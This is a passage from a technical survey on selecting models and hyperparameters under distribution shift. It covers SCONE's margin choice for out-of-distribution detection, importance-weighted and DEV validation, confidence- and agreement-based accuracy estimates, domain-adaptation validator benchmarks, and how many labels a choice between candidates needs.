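The accepted-share rule would do even worse than ID accuracy on the CIFAR-10 table. It would choose the detector without a margin, which rejects the most wild data (58.49%) and has a regret of 31.9 points in OOD accuracy. House numbers make up only 10% of the wild data, and a 5% rejection rate on the clean images would add 2 points, so most of the rejected images must be noisy, and the detector must reject about 93% of all noisy images. It is still the right choice for someone who cares only about detecting new classes, since its FPR95 is the lowest of the eight.

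This comparison is only indicative. The last column counts inputs with an energy above 0, whereas the accepted-share rule would give each detector its own threshold, as FPR95 does. For example, if 95% of ID images have an energy below −10, the FPR95 threshold is at −10 or lower. A noisy image with an energy of −5 would then be rejected at that threshold but counted as accepted in the last column. Part of the fall in the rejected share may therefore come from lowering all the energies while keeping the cutoff at 0.

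### Choosing the margin where the rejected share drops

Bai and colleagues use the last column differently. They run each candidate on held-out wild data and look for a sudden drop in the share rejected, which they call a phase transition. In the table, the share falls from 55.54% at η = −2 to 17.30% at η = −10, so they choose −10. In their explanation, the detector separates ID images from everything else when the margin is small, and mainly rejects the new class after the drop.

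On this table, the rule has zero regret in OOD accuracy and needs no labels for the wild data. It succeeds because the measurement it uses varies greatly between candidates. It also does better than a more obvious use of the same measurement. If we knew that 10% of the wild data were new classes, we could aim to reject those plus 5% of the clean images, 12% in all. The margin closest to that target is −50, which has almost the same OOD accuracy as −10 but an FPR95 more than 8 points higher.

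The drop is easy to see because the grid has no value between −2 and −10, so we can't tell from the table whether the change is sudden. If margins of −3, −4, −6 and −8 had rejected 50%, 42%, 31% and 22%, there would be no single drop to choose. One of these margins might also be a better choice than −10, with most of the gain in OOD accuracy and a lower FPR95, but the rule can't select it unless the grid includes it.

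There also has to be a drop, and if it comes from shifted images that the detector stops rejecting, it can't be larger than their share of the wild data. At π_c = 0.5 the drop could be as large as 50 points, but at π_c = 0.1 it could be at most 10, which would be harder to tell from a gradual decline. Bai and colleagues report η = −10 for all five mixtures in the earlier table, including the one that had no noisy images to cause a drop.

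Even a clear drop doesn't show what the detector has started to accept. Between −2 and −10, the number of rejected pictures falls by 382 per 1,000. We know that most of these pictures belong to known classes, because only 100 per 1,000 are house numbers, but a practitioner wouldn't know that. If the wild data contained many vans that looked much like cars, and "van" was not a known class, the same drop could mean that the detector had begun to accept the vans. The rule therefore assumes that the group nearest to the ID data belongs to the known classes. The shadows in the hospital example pose the same difficulty.

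The published evidence for the rule is thin. Bai and colleagues show the rejected share for only this one mixture. They also used the rule on 19 kinds of image corruption, one at a time, and compared the chosen margin with no margin. On average, OOD accuracy rose by 8.6 points and FPR95 by 6.0. The averages hide very different cases:

| Corruption | OOD accuracy, no margin | OOD accuracy, chosen margin | FPR95, no margin | FPR95, chosen margin |
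|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | 38.22% | 69.32% | 1.63% | 12.80% |
| Zoom blur | 69.15% | 90.87% | 0.38% | 7.72% |
| Snow | 88.10% | 90.85% | 2.42% | 13.22% |
| Saturated colours | 92.45% | 93.38% | 1.26% | 10.27% |
| Defocus blur | 94.76% | 94.86% | 0.88% | 11.19% |
| Fog | 94.69% | 94.71% | 1.06% | 1.35% |

The gain in OOD accuracy was more than 15 points for six corruptions and less than 1 point for eight. In two of those eight, defocus blur and saturated colours, FPR95 rose by 9 points or more. Without a margin, the classifier already handled defocused images almost as well as sharp ones, so there was little to gain. Calculating the rule's regret on these corruptions would require results for the other margins.

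For PACS, Bai and colleagues selected models by training-domain validation instead. SCONE's average there was 86.4%, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training.

### Who decides between classifying and rejecting

The best row in the margin table depends on how bad it is to accept an unknown input compared with misclassifying a shifted image of a known class. Per 1,000 wild images, moving from η = −2 to η = −10 lets the classifier get about 131 more noisy images right but makes the detector accept about 8 more house numbers. So −10 is the better choice if accepting an unknown input is less than 17 times as bad as misclassifying a noisy image. For defocus blur, using the chosen margin instead of none gets only half an image more right and accepts about 10 more house numbers, so a margin is worthwhile only if misclassifying a blurred image is at least about 20 times as bad as accepting an unknown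 input.

How much each kind of error matters depends on the application, so the system's owner has to decide. For a car, failing to recognise a vehicle in snow and mistaking a deer for a vehicle have different consequences, and wild data contain no information about them.

The calculation is also simpler than the real choice, because OOD accuracy includes the classifier's answers even for pictures that the detector rejects. In use, a rejected picture might go to a person, which takes time but causes no wrong decision. A better measure would be the share of shifted inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, but measuring it requires labels for the shifted data.

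Some covariate-shifted inputs should be rejected even though they belong to known classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and notes that the boundary is "not universally defined". A car with snow on its roof is still recognisable, but a picture taken through a snow-covered lens can't show whether a car is there. Accepting that picture because its true class is "car" would be a mistake. R₂ can count as an error rate only after someone decides how much degradation is acceptable.

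*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves that, for detectors based on the highest class probability, lowering the detection loss in training raises a lower bound on the classifier's error under covariate shift. A higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a higher error, because the error may already be well above the bound. As Naiknaware and colleagues restate the theorem, the bound is also lower when shifted inputs and new classes are easier to tell apart, which leaves more room to do well at both detection and classification.

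The conflict also varies in the experiments. When the new class was photographs of textures instead of house numbers, SCONE's margin improved both measures, raising OOD accuracy from 83.14% to 85.56% and lowering FPR95 from 39.10% to 37.15%.

### How later methods choose their settings

A later method for the same mixture improves on SCONE's compromise in some cases and returns to ID validation. Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, train a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image and to images with the same label. They then detect new classes by their distance from the ID images. With house numbers as the new class, OOD accuracy was 86.62% and FPR95 was 0.13%, both better than SCONE's results at any margin in its table.

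The method has two main weights, one for labelled pairs and one for unlabelled pairs, and Wang and Li choose them by ID accuracy on a validation set. They show eight combinations with textures as the new class:

| Weights (labelled, unlabelled) | ID validation accuracy | OOD accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 | 96.76% | 81.40% | 12.05% |
| 0.5, 2 | 95.72% | 78.23% | 17.66% |
| 0.1, 2 | 95.36% | 77.98% | 20.20% |
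| 1, 2 | 94.96% | 81.92% | 24.99% |
| 1, 1 | 94.24% | 65.58% | 14.00% |
| 0.1, 1 | 93.92% | 74.58% | 21.50% |
| 0.02, 1 | 89.04% | 60.60% | 46.01% |
| 0.02, 2 | 88.52% | 70.31% | 52.16% |

ID validation picks the top row, which has the lowest FPR95 and an OOD accuracy only 0.52 points below the best. The rule works well here, although it had a regret of 26 points for SCONE. ID accuracy now varies by 8.2 points instead of 0.35, probably because poor weights damage the representation for all three kinds of data. A practitioner can check the spread of ID accuracy without any OOD labels. A wide spread doesn't guarantee a good choice, as Colored MNIST showed, but ID accuracy can't be used to choose between candidates when it differs by no more than sampling noise.

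Naiknaware and colleagues keep SCONE's margin and add a penalty, with its own weight, for sudden changes in confidence over time. They list learning rates and batch sizes but no rule for choosing the margin. They also reran SCONE on CIFAR-10 with added noise, using the same type of network as Bai and colleagues. With house numbers as the new class, OOD accuracy was 59.25% and FPR95 was 56.08%, far worse than the original 84.69% and 10.86%. The margin, the strength of the noise or the training could account for the difference. Whatever the cause, a margin of −10 isn't a safe default for other setups.

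Another approach is to have people label a small, selected part of the wild data, as in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024).

Applied work also leaves it unclear how settings are chosen. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested detectors on photographs of diseased apple leaves. Shah included WOODS but left out SCONE because the training images were already so heavily altered that any further shift made the leaves unrecognisable. Shah ran small searches for each method and reports the "best-performing configuration found", but does not specify the data or measure used to choose it.

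ID accuracy would have been an unreliable guide to choosing a method in that study. The network with the highest ID accuracy, 94.4%, was trained with an extra class for images known to be OOD. It was also the best detector, with an FPR95 of 0.1% on pictures of flowers. Without that network, selecting by ID accuracy would have meant choosing one with 94.2% accuracy and an FPR95 of 74.5% over another with 92.3% accuracy and an FPR95 of 21.2%.

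ID validation revealed one serious failure. In Shah's first attempts with WOODS, the penalty for rejecting too many ID images grew out of control, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID images rose from −8 towards 0. Shah fixed this by slowing the growth of the penalties, capping them, and raising the permitted rejection rate α from 0.05 to 0.1.

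## Can accuracy on shifted data be estimated without labels?

Choosing a margin for snow would be easier if we could estimate each candidate's accuracy on snowy cars. Validators are meant to estimate this accuracy, or at least rank the candidates, using unlabelled target data. The hospital example showed that no validator can succeed under every shift, so each one depends on an assumption about the shift. Most also assume that the target data contain only known classes, which excludes snowy images of an unknown class such as deer.

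### Reweighting the validation examples

Suppose ID inputs have density p(x) and target inputs have density q(x), and the probability of each label given the input is the same in both. Let ℓ(x) be the chance that a candidate misclassifies input x. Its target error is then

∫ q(x) ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x) dx

The right side is an average over ID inputs in which each input counts w(x) = q(x)/p(x) times. This makes it possible to estimate target error from n labelled ID examples:

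(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if the candidate misclassifies example i and 0 otherwise. This method is importance-weighted validation.

For example, suppose 90% of the ID pictures show daylight and 10% show dusk, while in winter 40% will show daylight and 60% dusk. Each daylight picture gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and each dusk picture gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. Two candidates make these mistakes on 1,000 ID pictures:

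| Candidate | Mistakes on 900 daylight pictures | Mistakes on 100 dusk pictures | ID error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 20 | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| B | 54 | 10 | 6.4% | 8.4% |

A's weighted error is (36 × 0.44 + 20 × 6)/1,000. A has the lower error in ID validation, but B has the lower error after importance weighting. B is the better choice for winter if dusk pictures are otherwise the same.

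As in the hospital example, the weighted estimate is noisier. A's has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 0.7 without weights.

The labelled examples may be a biased sample. Hospitals, for example, learn some outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this by also dividing each example's weight by the probability that such an example has a label. If only half of the dusk pictures had labels, each labelled one would count 12 times instead of 6. Their full method adds a further correction for bias. In tests that included eICU records, it estimated target error more accurately than methods that handled only the shift or only the missing labels.

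### Deep Embedded Validation

Nobody knows the densities p and q for photographs. Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimates the weights with a domain classifier, a small model that learns to tell ID inputs from target inputs. If the domain classifier gives an input probability M of being ID, the weight is

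w = (n_ID/n_target) · (1 − M)/M

where n_ID and n_target are the numbers of inputs it was trained on. If these are equal, an ID picture with M = 0.2 gets a weight of 4, and one with M = 0.01 gets 99.

The domain classifier takes each candidate model's learned features as input, rather than the raw images. When an adaptation method makes the in-distribution and target features similar, the importance weights computed from the classifier's output don't become extreme.

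DEV also reduces noise with a technique called a control variate. The true average weight is 1, so if the average in a sample is higher, the sample has too many heavily weighted examples. DEV corrects for this:

DEV error = mean(wℓ) + η · (mean(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(wℓ, w)/Var(w)

Suppose the 1,000 validation pictures include 120 dusk pictures instead of 100. If A's error rates in daylight and at dusk stay the same, the average weight rises to 1.11 and the weighted error to 16.0%. In this example η is −0.213, so the correction brings the estimate back to 13.6%. Most of the noise here comes from chance variation in A's errors on the dusk pictures, which the correction can't remove, so the standard error falls only from 2.7 to 2.4 points.

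In You and colleagues' experiments, DEV chose almost as well as an oracle. These are the target accuracies of the selected models:

| Dataset | ID validation | Importance weighting on pretrained features | DEV | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA (computer-rendered images to photographs) | 66.36% | 54.72% | 72.42% | 72.55% |
| Office-31 (office objects from three sources) | 82.58% | 83.69% | 87.75% | 88.16% |
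| Digits (three collections) | 85.18% | Not tested | 94.22% | 94.50% |

These searches were small, with 25 combinations on VisDA, and each covered settings of a single adaptation method. DEV did much worse in later, larger tests. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) explain in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that this is partly because η divides by the variance of the weights, so a candidate whose weights hardly vary can get an enormous score. They propose DEVN, which rescales the weights first.

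### When the weights are wrong or not enough

Reweighting can't account for inputs that the ID data lack, like the hospital's shadows. If the ID data contained no dusk pictures, every daylight picture would have a weight of 0.4. A's estimated error would be 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%, although its true winter error is 13.6%. The average weight of 0.4 would at least be a warning that 60% of the target was missing.

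Kaichao You and colleagues argue that adapted features overlap well enough to avoid this problem. But making features overlap can destroy the information needed to classify target inputs correctly. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the aligned representation gives source and target inputs the same distribution, so all the weights are 1 and DEV estimates an error of 0 for a candidate that is wrong on every target input. DEV is unbiased only if labels relate to the features in the same way in both domains. This condition can fail even when labels relate to the raw inputs in the same way.

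Overlap in the raw inputs isn't enough to estimate accuracy either. In Colored MNIST, every combination of shape and colour occurs in both the training and test domains. Shape and colour predict different labels in 32.5% of the pooled training images and 70% of the test images. Weighting the training images to match the test mix gives an estimated accuracy of 74% for the classifier that follows colour and 53% for the one that follows shape. Their expected test accuracies are 10% and 75%. The estimates are wrong even though the weights are exactly right, because the relation between colour and label has changed.

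According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged.

### Scoring predictions on the target data

Other validators look at what a candidate predicts for the target inputs. The simplest measures confidence using entropy. If the candidate gives class j probability pⱼ, the entropy of its prediction is

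H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

One rule picks the candidate whose predictions have the lowest average entropy. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. The rule relies on accurate models being confident, but a model that confidently assigns every picture to the same class also has an entropy near 0.

To avoid choosing such a model, some validators also reward diverse predictions. InfoMax takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. Another validator calculates the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix of predictions with a row for each input and a column for each class. Musgrave and colleagues adapted this validator from BNM, a training method that maximises the same norm.

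Suppose a target set has four pictures, two from each of two classes:

| Candidate's predictions | Accuracy | Average entropy | InfoMax | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for each class, every time | Chance | 0.69 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Certain that all four belong to class 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Certain and correct | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| Certain, with the classes swapped | 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 2.83 |

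InfoMax and the nuclear norm rule out the second candidate but can't distinguish the last two. They can also score the wrong candidate higher when the classes are unbalanced. If nine of ten patients are healthy, a perfect model has a nuclear norm of 4.00, while one that confidently diagnoses five as ill has 4.47.

Soft neighbourhood density (SND) measures whether each target input has many close neighbours in the candidate's features or outputs. A high score can indicate tight clusters, but SND is also high when the network maps every input to a single cluster. Other validators, such as Musgrave and colleagues' ClassAMI, cluster the features and check how well the clusters match the predicted classes. These scores don't depend on which class name the candidate gives each cluster, so they can't detect swapped classes either.

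### When training has already optimised the score

Output-based validators are especially unreliable if training optimised the same quantity they measure. A hyperparameter setting that pushes the network towards more confident predictions will improve its entropy score, even after accuracy has started to fall.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) reports an extreme case in which choosing the model with the lowest entropy failed. The experiment used TENT, which adjusts a network to each batch of target images by minimising entropy, on Office-Home, a dataset with 65 classes. The candidate with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 2.37%, little better than guessing, whereas the network had an accuracy of 56.97% before adaptation. Adding the unadapted network to the candidates didn't help, because the 2.37% model still had the lowest entropy.

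Musgrave and colleagues measured how well the nuclear norm ranked checkpoints from different adaptation methods on 18 tasks, using a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. It scored 92.4 for ATDOC, which trains on its own predicted labels, but 43.2 for BNM, which maximises the nuclear norm directly. Training on the same quantity used for ranking can't be the whole explanation for low scores, since the nuclear norm scored 38.1 for BSP, which has a different objective.

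Ericsson and colleagues recommend computing validators on target inputs that the network did not use for adaptation. This improved the choices made with all the leading validators in their main experiments. It guards against overfitting to particular target inputs, but it doesn't help when a network has learned to give every input the same class, because that network will be just as confident on new inputs.

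### Training back from target to source

Reverse validation, also called circular validation, tests whether what a method learned about the target is useful for predicting the original labels:

1. Adapt a model from the labelled ID data to the target, and use it to label the target inputs.
2. Treat those predicted labels as correct, and adapt a second model from the target back to the ID data.
3. Compare the second model's predictions on the ID inputs with their true labels.

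If the first model labelled the target almost at random, the second has little to learn from and will probably score badly. But the second adaptation can undo the first one's mistake. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the aligned representation swaps the two classes in the target, and adapting back through the same alignment swaps them again, so reverse validation gives a perfect score to a model that is wrong on every target input.

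The method also requires training two models for every setting. Musgrave and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it normally compares whole training runs, so a practitioner would still need another rule to choose a checkpoint.

### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

The scores above rank candidates without saying how accurate they are. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), estimates accuracy itself. Let s(x) be the candidate's confidence in its answer, such as its highest class probability. ATC uses labelled ID validation data to find the threshold t at which the share of examples with low confidence equals the share of mistakes:

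(1/n) Σᵢ 1{s(xᵢ) < t} = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

The estimated target accuracy is the share of the m target inputs with confidence of at least t:

(1/m) Σⱼ 1{s(x̃ⱼ) ≥ t}

Suppose a candidate gets 940 of 1,000 sunny pictures right. ATC then sets t so that 940 answers have confidence of at least t and the other 60 fall below it. If t is 0.70 and 750 of 1,000 snowy pictures reach 0.70, ATC estimates an OOD accuracy of 75%. The 60 answers below t needn't be the 60 wrong ones, because only the counts have to match.

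ATC assumes that the share of low-confidence answers still matches the share of mistakes after the shift. Setting the threshold separately for each candidate corrects for a model that is generally too confident on ID data, but not for one that becomes too confident only in snow.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Comparing several models gives another estimate. The agreement of two classifiers f and g on m target inputs is

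(1/m) Σⱼ 1{f(x̃ⱼ) = g(x̃ⱼ)}

Two classifiers that give different answers can't both be right, so if they disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error is at least 10%. Estimating the error itself, rather than a lower bound, requires a further assumption.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a useful regularity in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). When neural networks' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line on probit axes, the agreement between pairs of networks falls on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the slope a and intercept b to the agreement rates, then estimate each network's accuracy from

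probit(target accuracy) = a · probit(ID accuracy) + b

Suppose a = 0.8 and b = −0.5. The estimated target accuracy is then 86.4% for a network with 97.7% ID accuracy and 79.3% for one with 95.0%. These estimates may be good forecasts, but they can't improve selection, because as long as the slope is positive, the formula ranks the candidates in the same order as their ID accuracies.

Scoring candidates by their agreement with a reference can change their ranking. One rule that *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* tests treats an ensemble's predictions as labels and estimates each candidate's accuracy from them. This works if the candidates make different mistakes. But if nine of ten candidates classify by colour, the ensemble will too, and the one that classifies by shape will get the lowest score.

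A model trained on other data may not make the same mistakes as the candidate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore builds its reference from both the candidate and an outside foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data. It gives more weight to whichever model is more confident. Its estimates were consistently better than those of earlier methods, but they still depend on the outside model being right where the candidate is wrong.

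### Why a good estimate can still choose badly

If an estimator overstates every candidate's accuracy by 10 points, the best candidate will still have the highest estimate. But much smaller errors can lead to the wrong choice if they differ between candidates. For example, if models A and B have true accuracies of 74% and 75% but estimated accuracies of 76% and 74%, the estimates are off by only 1 or 2 points, yet they favor A.

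As with accuracy on the line, a high R² across varied models is little evidence that an estimator can rank candidates with similar accuracy. If its errors on different models are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 3 points, it will misrank two candidates that differ by 1 point about 41% of the time.

The highest accuracy estimate also tends to be too high because of luck, as in ordinary validation. With 64 equally accurate candidates and errors of this size, it would be about 7 points too high on average.

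### The 2022 and 2023 benchmarks

Musgrave and colleagues compared validators on a million checkpoints. They ran ten adaptation methods on 31 tasks, with 100 hyperparameter settings for each method and 20 checkpoints from each run. To measure ranking quality, they used a rank correlation that gives extra weight to checkpoints with a high score or high accuracy, since these matter most for selection. These are averages over the 18 tasks from Office-31 and Office-Home, multiplied by 100:

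| Validator | Weighted rank correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| ID validation accuracy | 86.7 |
| DEVN, on features | 81.2 |
| ClassAMI, on ID and target features | 75.9 |
| Nuclear norm, on target predictions | 57.0 |
| Entropy, on target predictions | 44.4 |
| DEV, best of three versions | 30.1 |
| SND, best of nine versions | −74.6 |

ID validation was the best rule on these datasets, and SND ranked checkpoints in almost reverse order. Results also depended on the version of the rule. For example, ClassAMI's correlation was −21.3 when it used only target features.

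On twelve tasks from DomainNet, ID validation did much worse. It ranked most checkpoints correctly but often put the unadapted network first. With the adaptation method DANN, on the task from clip art to real photographs, the models chosen by ID accuracy had a target accuracy of 44.1%, the same as without adaptation, while those chosen by the oracle reached 53.8%. Adapting a network can lower its ID accuracy while raising its target accuracy, and ID validation then favours the unadapted network.

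Musgrave and colleagues also used target labels to pick the best-correlated validator for each adaptation method. Even then, the selected models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than the oracle's. ID validation was the best validator for six methods, ClassAMI for three and the nuclear norm for one.

Ericsson and colleagues tested 15 validators with six adaptation methods on 21 shifts. They tried ten settings for each method and measured accuracy on separate target test images:

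| Selection rule | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| SND | 34.54% |
| Entropy | 62.14% |
| Nuclear norm | 64.32% |
| ID validation | 65.55% |
| Cluster agreement (AMI) | 66.29% |
| Oracle | 69.87% |

AMI had the highest average of the 15 validators, but it beat ID validation by only 0.74 points and trailed the oracle by 3.6. An unadapted network chosen by ID accuracy averaged 63.48%, so choosing with AMI gained less than half of the 6.4 points that adaptation could have added.

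Ericsson and colleagues also studied adaptation without access to the original ID data, which rules out ID validation of the adapted models. On Office-Home, models selected using V-measure, another measure of cluster agreement, averaged 61.30%, compared with 56.49% before adaptation and 64.89% for the oracle. Five of the twelve validators averaged 35% or less. A validator can therefore be useful when ID validation isn't possible, but a poor one can select adapted models that perform much worse than the unadapted model.

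### Newer benchmarks

In *SKADA-Bench* (2024), Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues compared validators on 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals, mostly using simpler adaptation methods that work on fixed features. Reverse validation had the highest correlation with target accuracy (0.71), followed by importance weighting (0.56) and MixVal (0.34), which blends target inputs and checks whether the predictions stay consistent. DEV, entropy and SND had correlations of at most 0.06. The researchers don't report a result for plain ID validation.

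These correlations pool results from different datasets, so a high correlation may partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, which don't help with choosing among candidates for one dataset. Models with an importance-weighted or reverse-validation score near 1 had true accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%. Choosing with the best validator instead of target labels lowered the accuracy of some adaptation methods by up to 10 points.

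In the largest recent test, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. They trained over 80,000 checkpoints with ten adaptation methods and compared 13 validators on 11 shifts between medical datasets. For each shift, they pooled the checkpoints from all the methods and used target labels to identify the best validator. The checkpoint it chose was still 6.4 points less accurate on average than the oracle's. Practitioners without target labels couldn't identify the best validator, so they would probably lose more accuracy.

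No validator was reliable across shifts. The table shows the accuracy of selected models on four tasks that involve recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The scans come from three phases of one research project, ADNI. Accuracy is averaged over the two diagnoses, so giving every patient the same diagnosis scores 50%.

| Selection rule | ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | ADNI-1 to ADNI-3 | ADNI-2 to ADNI-1 | ADNI-2 to ADNI-3 |
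|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 84.4% | 83.5% | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| Importance weighting | 76.7% | 64.9% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| DEV | 84.4% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| DEVN | 85.7% | 84.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Nuclear norm | 81.8% | 70.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Entropy | 50.0% | 52.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Oracle | 93.2% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

DEVN averaged 1.2 points more than ID validation, but results for the same rule often varied by 5 points or more between data splits. Importance weighting was the best of these rules on the last task and among the worst on the second. Selecting by entropy repeatedly yielded models no better than giving everyone the same diagnosis.

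The oracle's lead on these tasks is partly luck, because Xiong and colleagues selected its model and measured its accuracy on the same roughly 100 target scans. An accuracy of 85% on 100 scans has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the best of more than a thousand checkpoints will look better than it is. Luck can explain less of the largest gap, 10.6 points on a chest X-ray task, because the target collection there has 5,856 images.

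Choosing between adaptation methods was harder than choosing among checkpoints from a single method. On the first task, ID validation scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among BNM's checkpoints, but −0.04 among the ten highest-scoring checkpoints from each method. Part of this drop is expected because the second comparison includes only high-scoring checkpoints, though these are the ones a practitioner has to choose from.

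One way to avoid relying on a single validator is to average the predictions of the models that different validators select. Xiong and colleagues' ensemble, built without target labels, had an average accuracy of 78.0%, almost the same as the 78.2% for the best validator on each shift. But it isn't a safe default because it can include poor models, which lowered its accuracy on one chest X-ray task to 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best validator.

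None of these four benchmarks tested ATC or agreement-on-the-line as a way to select models. Evidence that either method estimates accuracy well is therefore only indirect evidence that selecting models with it would work well.

A method whose models are selected without target labels can beat methods tuned with them. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selected models for its new method by nuclear norm, while the competing methods' models were selected with target labels. The new method was still 12.4 points ahead on Terra Incognita. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show whether selecting by nuclear norm works better than selecting by another rule.

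### New classes in the wild data

The four benchmarks use target data with the same classes as the ID data. Wild data may also contain other classes, such as deer, for which the classifier has no correct answer. A useful validator should then measure accuracy only on inputs from the known classes, but it has no labels to identify those inputs.

Classes that appear only in the wild data can distort importance weights. Suppose dogs, a known class, make up 2% of the ID pictures. In the wild data, 10% of pictures show deer, and the rest have the same distribution as the ID data. If a candidate's features don't distinguish deer from dogs, the two together make up 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8% of the wild data, so dogs get a weight of 11.8 / 2 = 5.9. If the candidate misclassifies 30% of dogs and 5% of everything else, its true error on known classes is 5.5%, but its weighted error is 8.0%.

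A second candidate with the same error rates might have features that separate deer from dogs. No ID picture then resembles a deer, so every ID picture gets a weight of 0.9 and the weighted error is 5.0%. The rule would rank the second candidate ahead by 3 points, even though both are equally accurate on known classes. If no candidate confused deer with a known class, all the estimates would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change.

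Confidence-based estimates have the opposite problem, because they reward candidates that are confident about deer. Take 900 pictures of known classes and 100 of deer, and suppose ATC works perfectly on the known classes:

| Candidate | Known-class pictures above the threshold | Deer above the threshold | ATC estimate | True accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 0 | 72.0% | 80% |
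| B | 675 | 90 | 76.5% | 75% |

ATC picks B, which classifies known inputs less accurately and is confidently wrong about most of the deer. Entropy has the same bias toward confident models. Agreement can fail too, since two candidates may both classify a deer as a dog.

DEV can cope when some known classes are missing from the target. Kaichao You and colleagues tested this on Office-31 with only ten of the 31 classes in the target, and DEV's choices averaged 93.15% accuracy, compared with 93.34% for the oracle. They also mention targets with new classes but don't test them. DEV's overlap condition fails for such targets because the ID data contain no examples of the new classes.

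A detector can remove suspected unknowns before the validator runs. All the candidates should use the same detector so that their scores are based on the same images. But a detector that also rejects covariate-shifted inputs removes the ones most useful for estimating accuracy under shift. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained without a margin rejected about 93% of the noisy images, so a validator that used only the accepted images would mostly measure accuracy on clean ones.

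## How much would a few labels help?

In the hospital example, we couldn't choose between models A and B using unlabelled scans, but one label would be enough. The models disagree only on scans with shadows, and one of them is right on all of those. So a doctor who finds out whether one of those patients is ill knows which model to use. Most real choices take more labels, and the number needed is a measure of how much the lack of labels matters.

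### An easy choice and a hard one

Suppose a practitioner labels n randomly chosen shifted images and runs candidates A and B on all of them. If p_A and p_B are their true accuracies and their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between them equals three standard errors when

n = 9 [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Two of SCONE's margins in the earlier table, −2 and −10, have OOD accuracies of 58.47% and 84.69%, for which the formula gives n = 49. Half of the wild images in that experiment were noisy, so about 100 labelled wild images would include enough noisy ones. Those labels would have prevented the 26-point regret from choosing the margin by ID accuracy.

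The same 100 labels would help little with detection, because only about ten of the images would be house numbers. The two margins had FPR95s of 3.19% and 10.86%. Separating these by three standard errors takes about 195 house numbers, which means labeling roughly 2,000 wild images.

If two candidates near 85% differ by half a point, the formula gives about 92,000 images. Few people would label that many to gain half a point.

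These counts are for average accuracy, and checking every class separately takes more labels. For classifiers that return sets of labels, Han and colleagues prove that setting an accurate threshold for each of K classes takes a total number of labels proportional to K log K/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies this number by 20, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

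### Labelling only the disagreements

When two candidates give the same answer on an example, they are both right or both wrong, so its label doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Finding the examples where they disagree requires no labels, so only those examples need to be labeled.

Let d be the share of images on which exactly one candidate is right, and Δ the difference in accuracy. With random labelling, the number needed is 9(d − Δ²)/Δ². If one of the two candidates is right whenever they disagree, labelling only disagreements reduces this to 9(d² − Δ²)/Δ². For the half-point difference, that gives:

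| Exactly one candidate is right on | Labels, random images | Labels, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5% of images (unrelated mistakes) | 92,000 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 36,000 | 3,600 |
| 4% | 14,000 | 570 |
| 1% | 3,600 | 27 |

Two settings of one method often make mostly the same mistakes, so the lower rows may be more realistic for a hyperparameter search. If the two candidates disagree on 4% of images, the practitioner must still run both on about 14,000 unlabelled images to find 570 disagreements, but that usually takes little compute. For the easy choice, the number of labels needed falls from 49 to about 17 even if the candidates' mistakes are unrelated.

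The saving is smaller when both candidates can be wrong in different ways. This happens often with wild data, where one classifier may call a deer a dog and the other may call it a horse. The label "unknown" then does not help choose between them.

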